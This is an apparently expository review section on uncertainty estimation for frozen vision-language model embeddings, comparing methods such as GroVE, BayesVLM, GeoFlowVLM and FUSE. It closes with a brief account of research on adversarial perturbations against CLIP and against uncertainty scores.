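GroVE, the method in *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models*, replaces the adapter with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts the value at a point from known values at nearby points, and the variance of its prediction grows with distance from those known points.

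GroVE gives each image-caption pair a latent point with only 5 or 10 coordinates. One Gaussian process maps this point to the image's embedding, and another maps it to the caption's. Training adjusts the points and the processes to reproduce both embeddings, while a KL term pulls the two predicted distributions together. For a new embedding, GroVE searches for the latent point that best reproduces it and uses the average predicted variance at that point as the uncertainty score.

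According to the paper, an ambiguous embedding leaves the latent point uncertain, which adds to the variance. But the search it describes returns a single point, where the variance depends mainly on the distance to the training data. With GroVE's type of covariance function and one exactly known value at distance $r$, the variance is $1 - e^{-r^2/\ell^2}$, where $\ell$ is a learned length scale. It rises from 0 at the known point to 0.63 at distance $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$.

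On COCO with CLIP, GroVE scored 0.79 for image queries and 0.65 for caption queries. The score is the product of the two results of the level test and is ideally 1. ProbVLM scored 0.14 and −0.01. A baseline that used only the cosine distance between the image and caption embeddings scored 0.51 and 0.61, so GroVE added little for caption queries. With BLIP, another vision-language model, the baseline scored 0.80 for caption queries and GroVE scored only 0.22.

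GroVE did well even when trained on only three images from each of 150 bird species, scoring 0.35 and 0.31, while ProbVLM's scores were negative.

On questions about images, GroVE's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.24, compared with 0.56 for the unmodified model. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because GroVE answered 77.5% of the questions correctly. If the error is on a scale from 0 to 1, giving the same answers with 100% confidence would produce an error of about 0.23.

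### BayesVLM: a posterior over the last layer

A finite training set does not determine a model's weights exactly. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces BayesVLM, a method that estimates the remaining uncertainty in the last matrix of each encoder and computes the resulting uncertainty in the cosine similarity. For an image, the last matrix $P$ multiplies its input $\phi$ to give the embedding before scaling, $g = P\phi$. Captions have their own last matrix $Q$ and embedding $h$.

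The derivation starts with the posterior over $P$, which is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. CLIP's training penalises large weights, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The likelihood comes from the InfoNCE loss. Because this loss depends jointly on all the pairs in a batch, Baumann and colleagues hold the captions fixed when deriving the posterior over $P$, and the images fixed when deriving the posterior over $Q$.

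They then use a Laplace approximation, which is a Gaussian with the trained weights as its mean and the inverse of the loss's curvature as its covariance. If changing a weight slightly makes the loss rise steeply, the data determine that weight well and its variance is small. The full curvature matrix is too large to use, so they approximate it with two small matrices. $A$ summarises the feature vectors of the training images, and $B$ summarises how sharply the loss changes with the embedding. Adding the prior turns these into $\tilde A$ and $\tilde B$.

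Because $g$ is linear in $P$, it also has a Gaussian distribution:

$$g \sim \mathcal{N}\big(P\phi,\; (\phi^\top \tilde A^{-1}\phi)\,\tilde B^{-1}\big)$$

Only the number $\phi^\top \tilde A^{-1}\phi$ in the covariance depends on the image, and it sets the size of the cloud. The shape comes from $\tilde B^{-1}$ and is the same for all images. Suppose features have two coordinates and $\tilde A$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, because the training images had large values mainly in the first coordinate. Then the number is 0.01 for $\phi = (1, 0)$ and 1 for $\phi = (0, 1)$. The cloud is therefore larger for images whose features were weak or rare in the training data.

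The same example shows the advantage of using an earlier layer. If $P$ ignores the second coordinate, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ have the same embedding, but their numbers are 0.01 and 1.01. BayesVLM can therefore give different uncertainties to two images with the same embedding $z$, which no method using only $z$ can do.

The next step is the cosine similarity $s$. Baumann and colleagues keep only the variance of each coordinate and treat the coordinates as independent. The product $g_i h_i$ then has mean $\mu_{g,i}\mu_{h,i}$ and variance $\sigma_{g,i}^2\mu_{h,i}^2 + \sigma_{h,i}^2\mu_{g,i}^2 + \sigma_{g,i}^2\sigma_{h,i}^2$. The lengths of $g$ and $h$ are random too, and the method replaces them with fixed root-mean-square lengths, $L_g^2 = \sum_i(\mu_{g,i}^2 + \sigma_{g,i}^2)$ and likewise $L_h$. This gives

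$$\mathbb{E}[s] \approx \frac{\sum_i \mu_{g,i}\mu_{h,i}}{L_g L_h}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[s] \approx \frac{\sum_i \big(\sigma_{g,i}^2\mu_{h,i}^2 + \sigma_{h,i}^2\mu_{g,i}^2 + \sigma_{g,i}^2\sigma_{h,i}^2\big)}{L_g^2 L_h^2}$$

Suppose the mean vectors of an image and a caption have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.30. The image has a total variance of 0.2, spread evenly over 512 coordinates, and the caption has no variance. The expected similarity is then $0.30/\sqrt{1.2} = 0.274$, with a standard deviation of 0.018.

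CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before the softmax, which makes the standard deviation of the class score about 1.8. BayesVLM computes probabilities with the usual probit approximation, which divides each score by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the score's variance. The divisor here is about 1.5. If a second class has a similarity of 0.28, ordinary CLIP gives the first class 88%, and BayesVLM gives it 77%. The order of the classes stays the same here because both scores have the same variance.

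Estimating the curvature took 327,000 image-caption pairs and no further training. Accuracy hardly changed on most of the seven classification datasets, while the average calibration error fell from 6.2 to 2.3 percentage points. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant tuned on ImageNet, reached 3.8. Both methods had an average log loss of 1.02, compared with 1.09 for CLIP. Much of the improvement therefore comes from making the model less confident everywhere. The average calibration error stayed at 2.3 when Baumann and colleagues estimated the curvature from a different dataset, which helps when a model's training data is secret.

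### One distribution per class

A well-calibrated model's confidence scores can still be poor at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. To address this, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, reduce the frozen embeddings of labelled images to 128 dimensions and compute a mean and a covariance for each class. This needs no gradient training.

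For a new image, CLIP chooses a class as usual. The method computes the image's log-density under every class's Gaussian, applies a softmax and takes the value for the chosen class. It averages this value with CLIP's own top probability and subtracts the result from one.

Lin and colleagues compared several methods on the same CLIP model. The table gives the AUROC for separating misclassified images from correctly classified ones:

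| Score | ImageNet | Flowers | Food | Satellite images | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's top probability | 0.807 | 0.863 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.770 |
| ProbVLM | 0.502 | 0.431 | 0.529 | 0.427 | 0.466 |
| BayesVLM | 0.794 | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.615 | 0.738 |
| Intra-class method | 0.875 | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.911 |

BayesVLM ranked errors slightly worse than plain CLIP on all five datasets, although it was better calibrated. ProbVLM did no better than guessing, though it was designed and tested for retrieval.

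The intra-class method leads by a large margin, but the comparison is not quite fair because the method has labelled images of the test classes. Its softmax over class densities is a classifier trained on those labels. The score is high when this classifier's prediction differs from CLIP's, and on the satellite images, which CLIP classifies badly, this classifier's prediction may often be the better one. A user with labels could use them to correct predictions instead of only flagging them. Still, ten images per class were enough for the method to beat the others on ImageNet.

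The method also depends on new images resembling the labelled ones. When its Gaussians came from ordinary ImageNet photographs, it had an AUROC of 0.688 on ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally difficult photographs, while CLIP's top probability had an AUROC of 0.761.

Lin and colleagues concluded from example images that their score mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty. The formula supports this conclusion because a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. Log-densities of −10 and −20 give the same result as −110 and −120, so an image far from every class can still get a low uncertainty score if it is clearly nearest to one of them.

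### REPVLM: a density for images and one for texts

Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching*, keep the absolute density that this softmax cancels. Their method, REPVLM, estimates the density $p(z)$ of embeddings on the sphere and uses $-\log p(z)$ as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

REPVLM learns the density of embeddings by flow matching. Training draws a random point on the sphere and a real embedding, connects them by the shortest path, and trains a network to predict the velocity along it. The trained network can move points spread uniformly over the sphere to where the embeddings lie. To find the density at an embedding, REPVLM follows the flow backwards and adds up how much the flow squeezes or stretches the space along the way. One network handles both images and texts, with a switch between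 them, but it does not learn how an image relates to its caption.

Ju and colleagues justify the score in three steps. First, they derive, under a linear approximation, that an embedding is epistemically uncertain if small changes in the weights would move it a lot. Second, training reduces this sensitivity where there are many training inputs, but only on average. Third, they assume that inputs from dense regions have embeddings in dense regions.

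The third step conflicts with another effect of contrastive training, which pushes embeddings to spread evenly over the sphere. If they were spread perfectly evenly, the density would be the same everywhere and the score would be useless. Real CLIP embeddings are far from evenly spread. In a later comparison, the fitted log-density of images averaged about 4.0 per dimension, while an even spread would give 2.05.

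### GeoFlowVLM: one joint density

*GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju et al., 2026) extends the approach to the joint density of an image embedding $e_I$ and a text embedding $e_T$. For each embedding, a mask sets whether the network generates it, conditions on it or ignores it. The same model therefore provides $p(e_I)$, $p(e_T)$, $p(e_I|e_T)$ and $p(e_T|e_I)$.

For a caption, the aleatoric score is

$$u_{\text{aleatoric}}(e_T) = -\mathrm{KL}\big(p(e_I|e_T)\,\|\,p(e_I)\big)$$

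The score compares the images that fit the caption with images in general. If a caption fits a fraction $f$ of all images equally well and no others, its score is $\log f$. "A photo" fits nearly every image and scores close to 0, the maximum. A caption that fits one image in ten scores −2.3, and one that fits one in a thousand scores −6.9. The model estimates the score using eight random draws from $p(e_I|e_T)$. This distribution can have several peaks and can lie anywhere on the sphere, so its position is not tied to that of the frozen vector.

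The epistemic score is for classification. If $e_T$ is the embedding of the class that CLIP chose, GeoFlowVLM and REPVLM use

$$u_{\text{GeoFlowVLM}} = -\log p(e_I) - \log p(e_T|e_I), \qquad u_{\text{REPVLM}} = -\log p(e_I) - \log p(e_T)$$

REPVLM's score would be high for an unusual image or an unusual class name, whether or not the two match. GeoFlowVLM's second term measures how often such an image comes with such a text.

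Fitting four densities that agree with each other was difficult. Knowing the caption should raise the average log-density of the image as much as knowing the image raises the average log-density of the caption. With a single network, the two gains were −24 and −488, although neither can be negative for true densities. Nautiyal and colleagues then split the network, so that one part learns the separate densities of images and captions and another learns how to correct each density when the other item in the pair is known. At the same stage of training, the gains were 34.5 and 35.6. The gains still differed on some test data, most clearly on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs.

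### Tests on the same data

Nautiyal and colleagues trained GeoFlowVLM and several earlier methods on the same million image-caption pairs from the web, then tested them on other datasets. One of the methods was AsymVLM (2025), which gives each text a distribution on the sphere and leaves images as points. The table shows the rank correlation between uncertainty level and Recall@1 for caption queries, with a large CLIP model and ten levels:

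| Method | Flickr30k | COCO | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbVLM | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.50 | −0.82 |
| AsymVLM, von Mises-Fisher version | −0.96 | −1.00 | −0.76 | +0.31 |
| GroVE | −0.35 | +0.15 | −0.23 | −0.32 |
| GeoFlowVLM | −0.94 | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.98 |

On Flickr30k and COCO, where each caption has one image marked as correct, the simpler methods did as well as GeoFlowVLM. GeoFlowVLM did better on the bird and flower datasets, where any image of the right class counts as correct. Its correlations were weaker for image queries, between −0.52 and −0.91 with CLIP, but it was the only method whose correlation was negative in all 16 combinations of dataset, search direction and encoder.

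A correlation near −1 can occur even when the effect is small, but Nautiyal and colleagues also report recall for COCO captions. CLIP's Recall@1 was 59.8% for the tenth of captions with the lowest aleatoric scores, 51.2% for a tenth in the middle and 30.0% for the tenth with the highest. If recall falls smoothly between these groups, the score would have an AUROC of only about 0.60 for detecting failed searches. In some of those failures, CLIP returned a correct image that COCO does not mark as a match.

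The random draws seem to vary more for ambiguous captions, as they should. When Nautiyal and colleagues matched five draws per caption to the nearest test images, at least two draws led to the same image for 70% of the most specific captions but only 21% of the most ambiguous ones.

For the epistemic scores, Nautiyal and colleagues rejected the 90% of ImageNet photographs with the highest uncertainty. CLIP's accuracy on the remaining 10% was 83.9% with GeoFlowVLM's score, 82.3% with REPVLM's and 81.2% with ProbVLM's dropout variance. With SigLIP, ProbVLM did best at 83.5%, followed by GeoFlowVLM at 81.0% and REPVLM at 79.7%. GeoFlowVLM beat REPVLM on all five datasets with both encoders, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. However, Nautiyal and colleagues did not compare these scores with the model's own top probability, which had beaten both ProbVLM and BayesVLM in Lin and colleagues' test.

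The extra information takes longer to compute. The aleatoric score takes 6.6 milliseconds per query, compared with about 0.001 milliseconds for ProbVLM. A faster setting takes 1.6 milliseconds and ranks queries almost as well.

Results for the same method vary greatly between papers. These are the rank correlations on COCO with CLIP:

| Method | Reported by | Image queries | Caption queries |
|---|---|---|---|
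| ProbVLM | Upadhyay and colleagues | −0.99 | −0.30 |
| ProbVLM | *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* | −0.72 | +0.09 |
| ProbVLM | Nautiyal and colleagues | −0.93 | −0.98 |
| GroVE | *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* | −0.90 | −0.81 |
| GroVE | Nautiyal and colleagues | −0.15 | +0.15 |

The papers used different CLIP models and training data, so the table does not show that any of them is wrong. GroVE's settings were tuned for smaller curated datasets and may not suit a million web captions. But a method whose usefulness depends this much on the setup needs to be tested on the user's own data.

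### Ambiguity or rarity

The papers also disagree about which uncertainty their scores measure. This is how each method works, with the type of uncertainty that its authors name:

| Method | Fitted part | Data | Output | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbVLM | Two adapters | Image-caption pairs | Distribution around each embedding | Both |
| GroVE | Latent points and two Gaussian processes | Image-caption pairs | Gaussian for each embedding | Ambiguity of the input |
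| BayesVLM | Curvature of the loss | 327,000 image-caption pairs | Distribution of the cosine similarity | Doubt about the weights |
| Intra-class method | Mean and covariance per class | Labelled images | Score for the predicted class | Mostly aleatoric |
| REPVLM | One flow network | Image-caption pairs | Separate image and text densities | Epistemic |
| GeoFlowVLM | One flow network in two parts | A million image-caption pairs | Joint density | Both |

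Ju and colleagues classify BayesVLM as purely aleatoric. That is hard to defend, because its spread comes from uncertainty about the weights and shrinks as the amount of data grows, which is what epistemic uncertainty usually means. The GroVE paper and Ju and colleagues both describe GroVE as a measure of ambiguity, but a Gaussian process's variance rises mainly with distance from the training data.

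Ju and colleagues read low density as a sign of the model's ignorance, but they also expect ambiguous inputs, such as distorted images, to lie in sparse regions. Density and ambiguity are different properties, since a sharp photograph of an okapi is rare but unambiguous, and the caption "a photo" is very common even though it fits almost anything. Shi and Jain found that heavily blurred faces all end up in the same part of the sphere. In a collection with many such images, that region would be dense, and unreadable faces would be scored as familiar.

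The two properties often occur together because ambiguous images tend to be less common than clear ones. This may be why density-like measures sometimes predict disagreement between annotators. Vector length, for example, is greater both in dense regions and for images that annotators agree on.

GeoFlowVLM separates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty more cleanly by comparing a conditional density with a general one, but each of its scores still mixes the two. The term $-\log p(e_T|e_I)$ in the epistemic score is large when the text is rarely paired with such an image, but also when the image has many plausible captions. If ten captions are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/10, so even a correct one adds 2.3 to the score, and that contribution is aleatoric.

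Nautiyal and colleagues measured how much the term depends on word frequency. Across 928 ImageNet classes, the term's rank correlation with the number of training captions containing the class name was −0.59. A clear photograph of a Brittany spaniel can get a high score because people usually just write "dog" in captions.

Rarity also affects the aleatoric score, but in the opposite direction. "An okapi" fits very few images on the web, so it counts as a highly specific caption. In a zoo archive with fifty okapi photographs, the same caption would be ambiguous.

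Nautiyal and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic score measures distance from the million pairs they used, not from the data that trained CLIP. Changing the reference collection can therefore test what an image's density measures. If someone refitted the density on zoo photographs, the okapi would become familiar, but a blurred picture would be just as hard to read. The part of an image's score that changes with the collection therefore cannot reflect information missing from the image.

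## What classifiers and search engines do with the uncertainty

A classifier or search index built for point embeddings must be changed before it can use uncertainty. Kirchhof's pretrained models output an embedding and an uncertainty score side by side, and an unmodified classifier or index uses the embedding and ignores the score. Such changes are therefore needed for uncertainties to "trickle down to all applications" that use the embeddings, as Kirchhof expects them to. The options depend on whether the classifier or index receives a full distribution or a single number.

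### Averaging over the embedding

A classifier that receives a distribution can make a prediction for every possible embedding and average the results, weighted by probability. For a linear classifier with two classes, this takes little extra work. The classifier computes a score $w \cdot z + b$ and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function. If the embedding is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ in coordinate $i$, the score is Gaussian too, with mean and variance

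$$m = w \cdot \mu + b, \qquad v = \sum_i w_i^2 \sigma_i^2$$

The average of the sigmoid over this Gaussian has no simple exact formula. The probit approximation, which BayesVLM also uses, gives

$$p \approx \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

For a mean score of 2, the results are:

| Variance of the score | Adjusted score | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|
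| 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

At a variance of 25, about a third of the possible embeddings have a negative score, so the classifier would assign them to the second class. A point embedding doesn't include the variance, so the classifier gives 0.88 in all three cases.

With two classes, averaging never changes which class is more probable, because a Gaussian with a positive mean always has more than half of its mass above zero. Averaging matters when an action depends on the probability itself. A system that acts only when the probability exceeds 0.8 would act in the first case but not in the other two.

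With more classes, the classifier's choice can change as well. The left digit of the half-hidden number is 1 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3. The number's average embedding coincides with that of a clear 27, so a classifier that picks the nearest digit position predicts 27 with full confidence. Averaging its predictions over the two possible readings gives 67% for 17 and 33% for 47. Averaging over a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives 28% for 27, 22% each for 17 and 37, and 11% for 47. This lowers the classifier's confidence appropriately, but its top prediction is still 27, which the number cannot be.

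Averaging also requires an accurate variance. If the true variance is 4 and the encoder outputs 25, the classifier gives a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.78. One way to address this is to train the classifier and the variances together. HET-XL, one of the eleven methods that Kirchhof and Mucsányi compared, draws samples from a predicted Gaussian in the embedding space and averages the class probabilities over them, so its training loss penalises variances that lead to bad predictions.

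In ProLIP, an image's variance does not affect the predicted class. Zero-shot classification picks the class caption with the smallest expected squared distance to the image, and the image's variance adds the same amount to every distance. Of the variances, only those of the captions could change the choice, and they seem to matter little. ProLIP combines 80 captions per class, such as "a photo of" and "a low resolution photo of" the object, and assigns the result the average of their variances. The average of 80 independent Gaussians should have 1/80 of that variance. When Chun and colleagues used the smaller value, ImageNet accuracy changed only from 74.58% to 74.51%.

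### Doubt that matters to one task and not to another

With the formula for $v$, the same embedding can be certain for one task and uncertain for another, and neither classifier needs extra training. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding separates dogs from other animals and the second separates two breeds. A photograph clearly shows a dog but the breed is unclear, so the variances are 0 and 25. A classifier that detects dogs has $w = (1, 0)$ and a score variance of 0. One that distinguishes the breeds has $w = (0, 1)$ and a score variance of 25. If both mean scores are 2, the first classifier outputs a probability of 88% and the second 65%.

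A single number cannot do this, and neither can a von Mises-Fisher distribution, whose one concentration applies to all directions. Kirchhof and Mucsányi nevertheless argue that one number is enough. They claim that for every downstream task, the loss rises with the uncertainty about the embedding, and they rest this on the data-processing inequality. For a label $y$, an image $x$ and its embedding $e(x)$, the inequality is

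$$I(y;\, e(x)) \le I(y;\, x)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. So the encoder cannot add information about the label, and no later module can recover what the encoder drops.

But the inequality compares an image with its embedding, on average over all images and for one label at a time. It does not compare two images with each other, and it does not connect the uncertainty about one label with the error on another. Two photographs are enough to break the claim. The table gives the error rate of the best possible guess:

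| What the photograph could show | "Which kind of animal is it?" | "Is it a dog?" |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight dog breeds, all equally likely | 87.5% | 0% |
| A husky or a wolf, equally likely | 50% | 50% |

No single score can put the two photographs in the right order for both questions, because the first photograph should have the higher score for the first question and the lower score for the second.

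The weaker claim, that a score is useful for many tasks, has better support. The pretrained uncertainty head worked on most collections of unseen photographs, but it failed on house numbers and satellite images. On ImageNet, ProLIP's variance varied in the opposite direction from the one expected. In all three failures, the score seems to measure uncertainty about a different question from the one it was used to answer.

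In his 2024 thesis, Kirchhof argues for uncertainties specialised to each task. The loss defines what counts as an error, so a user who wants to detect outliers should train the uncertainty module on an outlier detector's errors, and a user who wants to classify should train it on the classifier's loss. He now presents the pretrained score as a starting point for users to retrain on their own data. This role is more modest than the one the inequality was supposed to justify, and I think it fits the evidence better.

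### Refusing queries and cleaning the database

A module that receives only a single uncertainty score can sort inputs by it, refuse the most uncertain ones, or pass them to a person. To set a threshold for refusing, an operator can take a few hundred queries with known answers, sort them from least to most uncertain, and accept them in that order as long as the error rate among accepted queries stays below a limit.

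In image search, there are two places to apply a threshold. An uncertain query is probably in the wrong place, so its neighbours mean little. An uncertain database image may turn up as the neighbour of a query it has nothing to do with. Kirchhof and colleagues tested both with their pretrained score, removing the 10% most uncertain images of each class first from the queries and then also from the database. These are the shares of queries whose nearest neighbour had the wrong class:

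| Images used | Oxford Pets (unseen dataset) | ImageNet (familiar classes) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22.8% | 38.2% |
| Without uncertain queries | 19.6% | 34.3% |
| Also without uncertain database images | 16.3% | 30.7% |

On the pets, the first step cuts the error rate by 14% and the second by a further 17%. On ImageNet, each step cuts it by about 10%. The starting error on the pets was lower, however, and ImageNet improved slightly more in percentage points. The larger percentages on the pets therefore do not mean that the score works better on unseen data.

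The table also lets us estimate how many of the refused queries would have succeeded. The error on the pets is 22.8% over all queries and 19.6% over the accepted 90%, so about 52% of the refused queries must have been errors. The other 48% would have found a pet of the right breed. On ImageNet, about 73% of the refused queries were errors. With a perfect uncertainty score, all the refused queries would have been errors, and refusing the first 10% would have lowered the error rates to 14.2% on the pets and 31.3% on ImageNet.

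Picking the most uncertain 10% *of each class* requires labels, although Kirchhof and colleagues describe the procedure as fully unsupervised because the score needs none. Without labels, an operator would remove the most uncertain 10% overall, which could eliminate a much larger share of some breeds than of others. In a search engine for a photo archive, cleaning the database also makes the removed pictures impossible to find, so ranking them lower might be a better compromise.

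The same score can help people inspect a dataset. Kirchhof and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of six dog breeds, showing uncertain images as large, transparent circles. The centre of each cluster consisted of typical photographs. The large circles gathered at the borders and inside other breeds' clusters, and many of these images cut off part of the dog or showed it from an angle that hid the breed. Cleaning the database also works for this reason, because images at the borders are the most likely to be wrong neighbours.

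### More results for a vaguer query

Refusing a query is too strict when a user could easily look through ten pictures. A search engine can instead use the query's distribution to decide how many results to return. A 95% credible interval is a region that contains the true latent vector with 95% probability. For a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the natural choice is a round cap centred on the query's mean direction, and the engine returns every image whose mean direction lies inside the cap.

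On a sphere in three dimensions, the size of the cap follows from a short formula. Unless $\kappa$ is very small, the cap reaches the angle $\theta$ at which $1 - \cos\theta = -\ln(0.05)/\kappa$. For a database of 1,000 images spread evenly over the sphere, this gives:

| Concentration of the query | Angle from centre to edge | Images returned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14° | 15 |
| 10 | 46° | 150 |
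| 1 | 136° | 861 |

(The last row uses the exact formula.)

Kirchhof and colleagues show examples from a model trained with MCInfoNCE on CIFAR-10H. A clear picture of a car returns a single image, also of a car. A less clear picture of an animal returns cats and a dog, and very unclear pictures return images from several classes. Users can see from these results what the query might be, which they could not learn from a score alone.

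The examples look sensible, but they do not show that the intervals contain the latent vector 95% of the time. Their coverage depends on the absolute size of $\kappa$, which MCInfoNCE got wrong on artificial data. If the true $\kappa$ is 10 and the encoder outputs 20, the supposed 95% interval contains the latent vector only 78% of the time.

An operator with labelled queries could avoid this problem by using conformal prediction, which Kirchhof suggests as a next step. This method uses held-out data to adjust the size of the result lists until they contain a correct image for 95% of the queries. The guarantee then covers observable results instead of latent vectors, but it holds only on average over queries, and only if new queries resemble the held-out ones.

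### Weighting captions by their uncertainty

ProLIP's 80 captions per class do not suit every class equally well. For the black-footed ferret, "the origami black-footed ferret" and "the plastic black-footed ferret" have high variances, while "a cropped photo of" the animal has a low one. Chun and colleagues found that dropping the uncertain captions raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.07 percentage points, depending on the rule used to select them.

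They suspect that the variances of the captions for one class are too similar, and that the caption alone does not determine how well it describes the actual photographs. Their second method, Bayesian prompt re-weighting, therefore looks at images too:

1. Take some images of the class and draw random points from each image's distribution.
2. Treat the 80 caption distributions as a mixture, with one weight per caption.
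3. Start from weights that are lower for captions with higher variance.
4. Adjust the weights until the mixture explains the drawn points as well as possible.
5. Use the weighted combination of captions to represent the class.

Without labelled images, the method uses the images closest to the class captions instead, and accuracy rises by 0.12 points, or about 60 more correct answers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. With five labelled images per class, the gain is 0.99 points. With nine, it is 1.21 points, which brings accuracy to 75.8%.

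Most of the improvement therefore comes when labels are added. The learned weights favour "a low resolution photo" for classes whose photographs mostly have low resolution. A model with point embeddings could also learn this from five labelled images. Even without variances or labels, using 80 captions instead of the single caption "a photo of" adds 0.9 points.

The variances make a larger difference when the model has to produce a series of captions for an image that runs from general to specific, such as from "water sports" to a full description of a kite surfer. The usual method moves in 50 steps from the embedding of an empty caption to that of the best-matching caption and collects the captions along the way. Chun and colleagues instead start halfway between the empty caption and the caption that most includes the image, according to ProLIP's inclusion score. Precision rose from 31.7%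 to 41.1%, while recall stayed at about 68%. The new method found the correct most general caption for 23.3% of images, up from 0.1%.

### Choosing training examples

Labelling the images with the highest predicted loss first, as Yoo and Kweon did, can waste money on unreadable pictures. An annotator can only guess what a badly blurred photograph shows, whereas labelling a sharp photograph of an animal unfamiliar to the model, such as an okapi, gives the model new information.

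Recent methods therefore look for images with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty, and Kirchhof proposes using his pretrained score to measure the aleatoric part. He also proposes using it to filter images collected from the web, where removing poor data tends to improve the trained model, but he tested neither use.

Baumann and colleagues report that BayesVLM's embeddings make selecting training examples more efficient. The embeddings suit this task because their uncertainty is epistemic.

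### Predicting whether an answer is right

Some encoders pass their embeddings to a language model. In LLaVA, for instance, a CLIP encoder processes an image and a language model answers questions about it. *FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) estimates whether such an answer is right by combining two sources of uncertainty.

The first is the uncertainty of the embeddings. A pair of Gaussian processes, trained much as in GroVE, predicts a variance for the image and for the question, and $s$ is the average log-variance. The second is the variation in the answers. The model answers the same question 50 times, with some randomness, and the method measures the volume that the answers' internal vectors span. This volume is small if the answers all mean the same thing.

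FUSE treats the true uncertainty $u$ as a latent number. The embeddings provide a first guess, a Gaussian with mean $\alpha_0 + \beta_0 s$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. The answers provide a second estimate $\hat u$ with variance $\sigma_1^2$. Bayes' rule combines them in proportion to their precision, as in the merging of face photographs:

$$m = \frac{(\alpha_0 + \beta_0 s)/\sigma_0^2 + \hat u/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\sigma_1^2}$$

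The final score is $m$ plus a multiple of the remaining standard deviation. Zhang and Carlone tested it on three collections of questions about images. The AUROC values show how well each score separates wrong answers from right ones:

| Score | VQAv2 | OKVQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding uncertainty only | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.283 |
| Variation in answers only | 0.853 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| Both | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |

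The combination is the best of the three, and it also beats UMPIRE, an earlier method based on variation in the answers, by 0.01 to 0.02. But the values in the first row are strangely far below 0.5, which means that the model was usually *more* accurate on inputs with uncertain embeddings. If its ranking were reversed, the embedding score would reach 0.770 on OKVQA, higher than the combination. Because the slope $\beta_0$ is fitted to held-out data, it can be negative, and the method may well be using the embedding score in reverse. That can improve predictions, but it does not support the paper's interpretation of the score as a measure of the input's ambiguity.

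It is also unclear how much the embeddings contribute. By the paper's formulas, 50 answers with vectors of 5,120 coordinates, a typical size for a language model of this scale, determine $\hat u$ with a standard deviation of about 0.003. The first guess would need to be almost as precise to change the estimate noticeably.

To decide when to answer, Zhang and Carlone use 500 held-out questions to choose a threshold at which at most 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. They prove that the error on new questions from the same distribution is at most the observed error plus $\sqrt{\ln(2T/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $T$ is the number of thresholds tried, $n$ is the smallest number of accepted questions allowed and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. With $T = 500$, $n = 250$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the added term is 14 percentage points. The actual error will usually be close to 20%, but the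 bound only guarantees that it is at most 34%.

FUSE misses errors that the model repeats. When asked how many calories a meal contained, LLaVA answered 1,000 every time. The dataset's answer was 950, but the uncertainty score was only 0.10. A photograph doesn't show enough to determine a meal's calories to within 50, so the embedding part should have caught this case. The language model never receives the score, so FUSE can suppress an answer but cannot make the model hedge or ask for a better picture.

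### Deliberately perturbed inputs

A threshold protects a system only if bad inputs get high uncertainty scores. An attacker can slightly change an image's pixels to cause an error. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that such attacks often make CLIP's class predictions both less accurate and more confident. On CIFAR-10, changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255 was enough, and they report the same tendency on several other datasets.

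Lu and colleagues measured the uncertainty of the class prediction, not a score attached to the embedding, but geometry suggests that many embedding scores have the same weakness. A successful attack moves an image's embedding towards the caption of a wrong class. If it ends up among the embeddings of clear images of that class, a score computed from the finished embedding has to treat the attacked image as one of them.

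ProLIP computes its variance with a separate token, so it could in principle do better, but its variance hardly rose under attack either. Accidental damage such as blur is easier to detect.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on attacked images, with a loss that keeps both the relative scores of the classes and their overall strength close to those for the clean image. After this training, attacked images again had higher uncertainty than clean ones.

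An attacker can also target the uncertainty itself. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks on a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its weights. The attacks make the network more uncertain about familiar handwritten digits and less uncertain about unfamiliar images from another dataset. Before the attacks, refusing inputs above an uncertainty threshold left mostly digits and gave high accuracy. Afterwards, accuracy fell sharply at every threshold. Raising the uncertainty was easier than lowering it, so it may be easier to get legitimate inputs refused than to get bad ones accepted.
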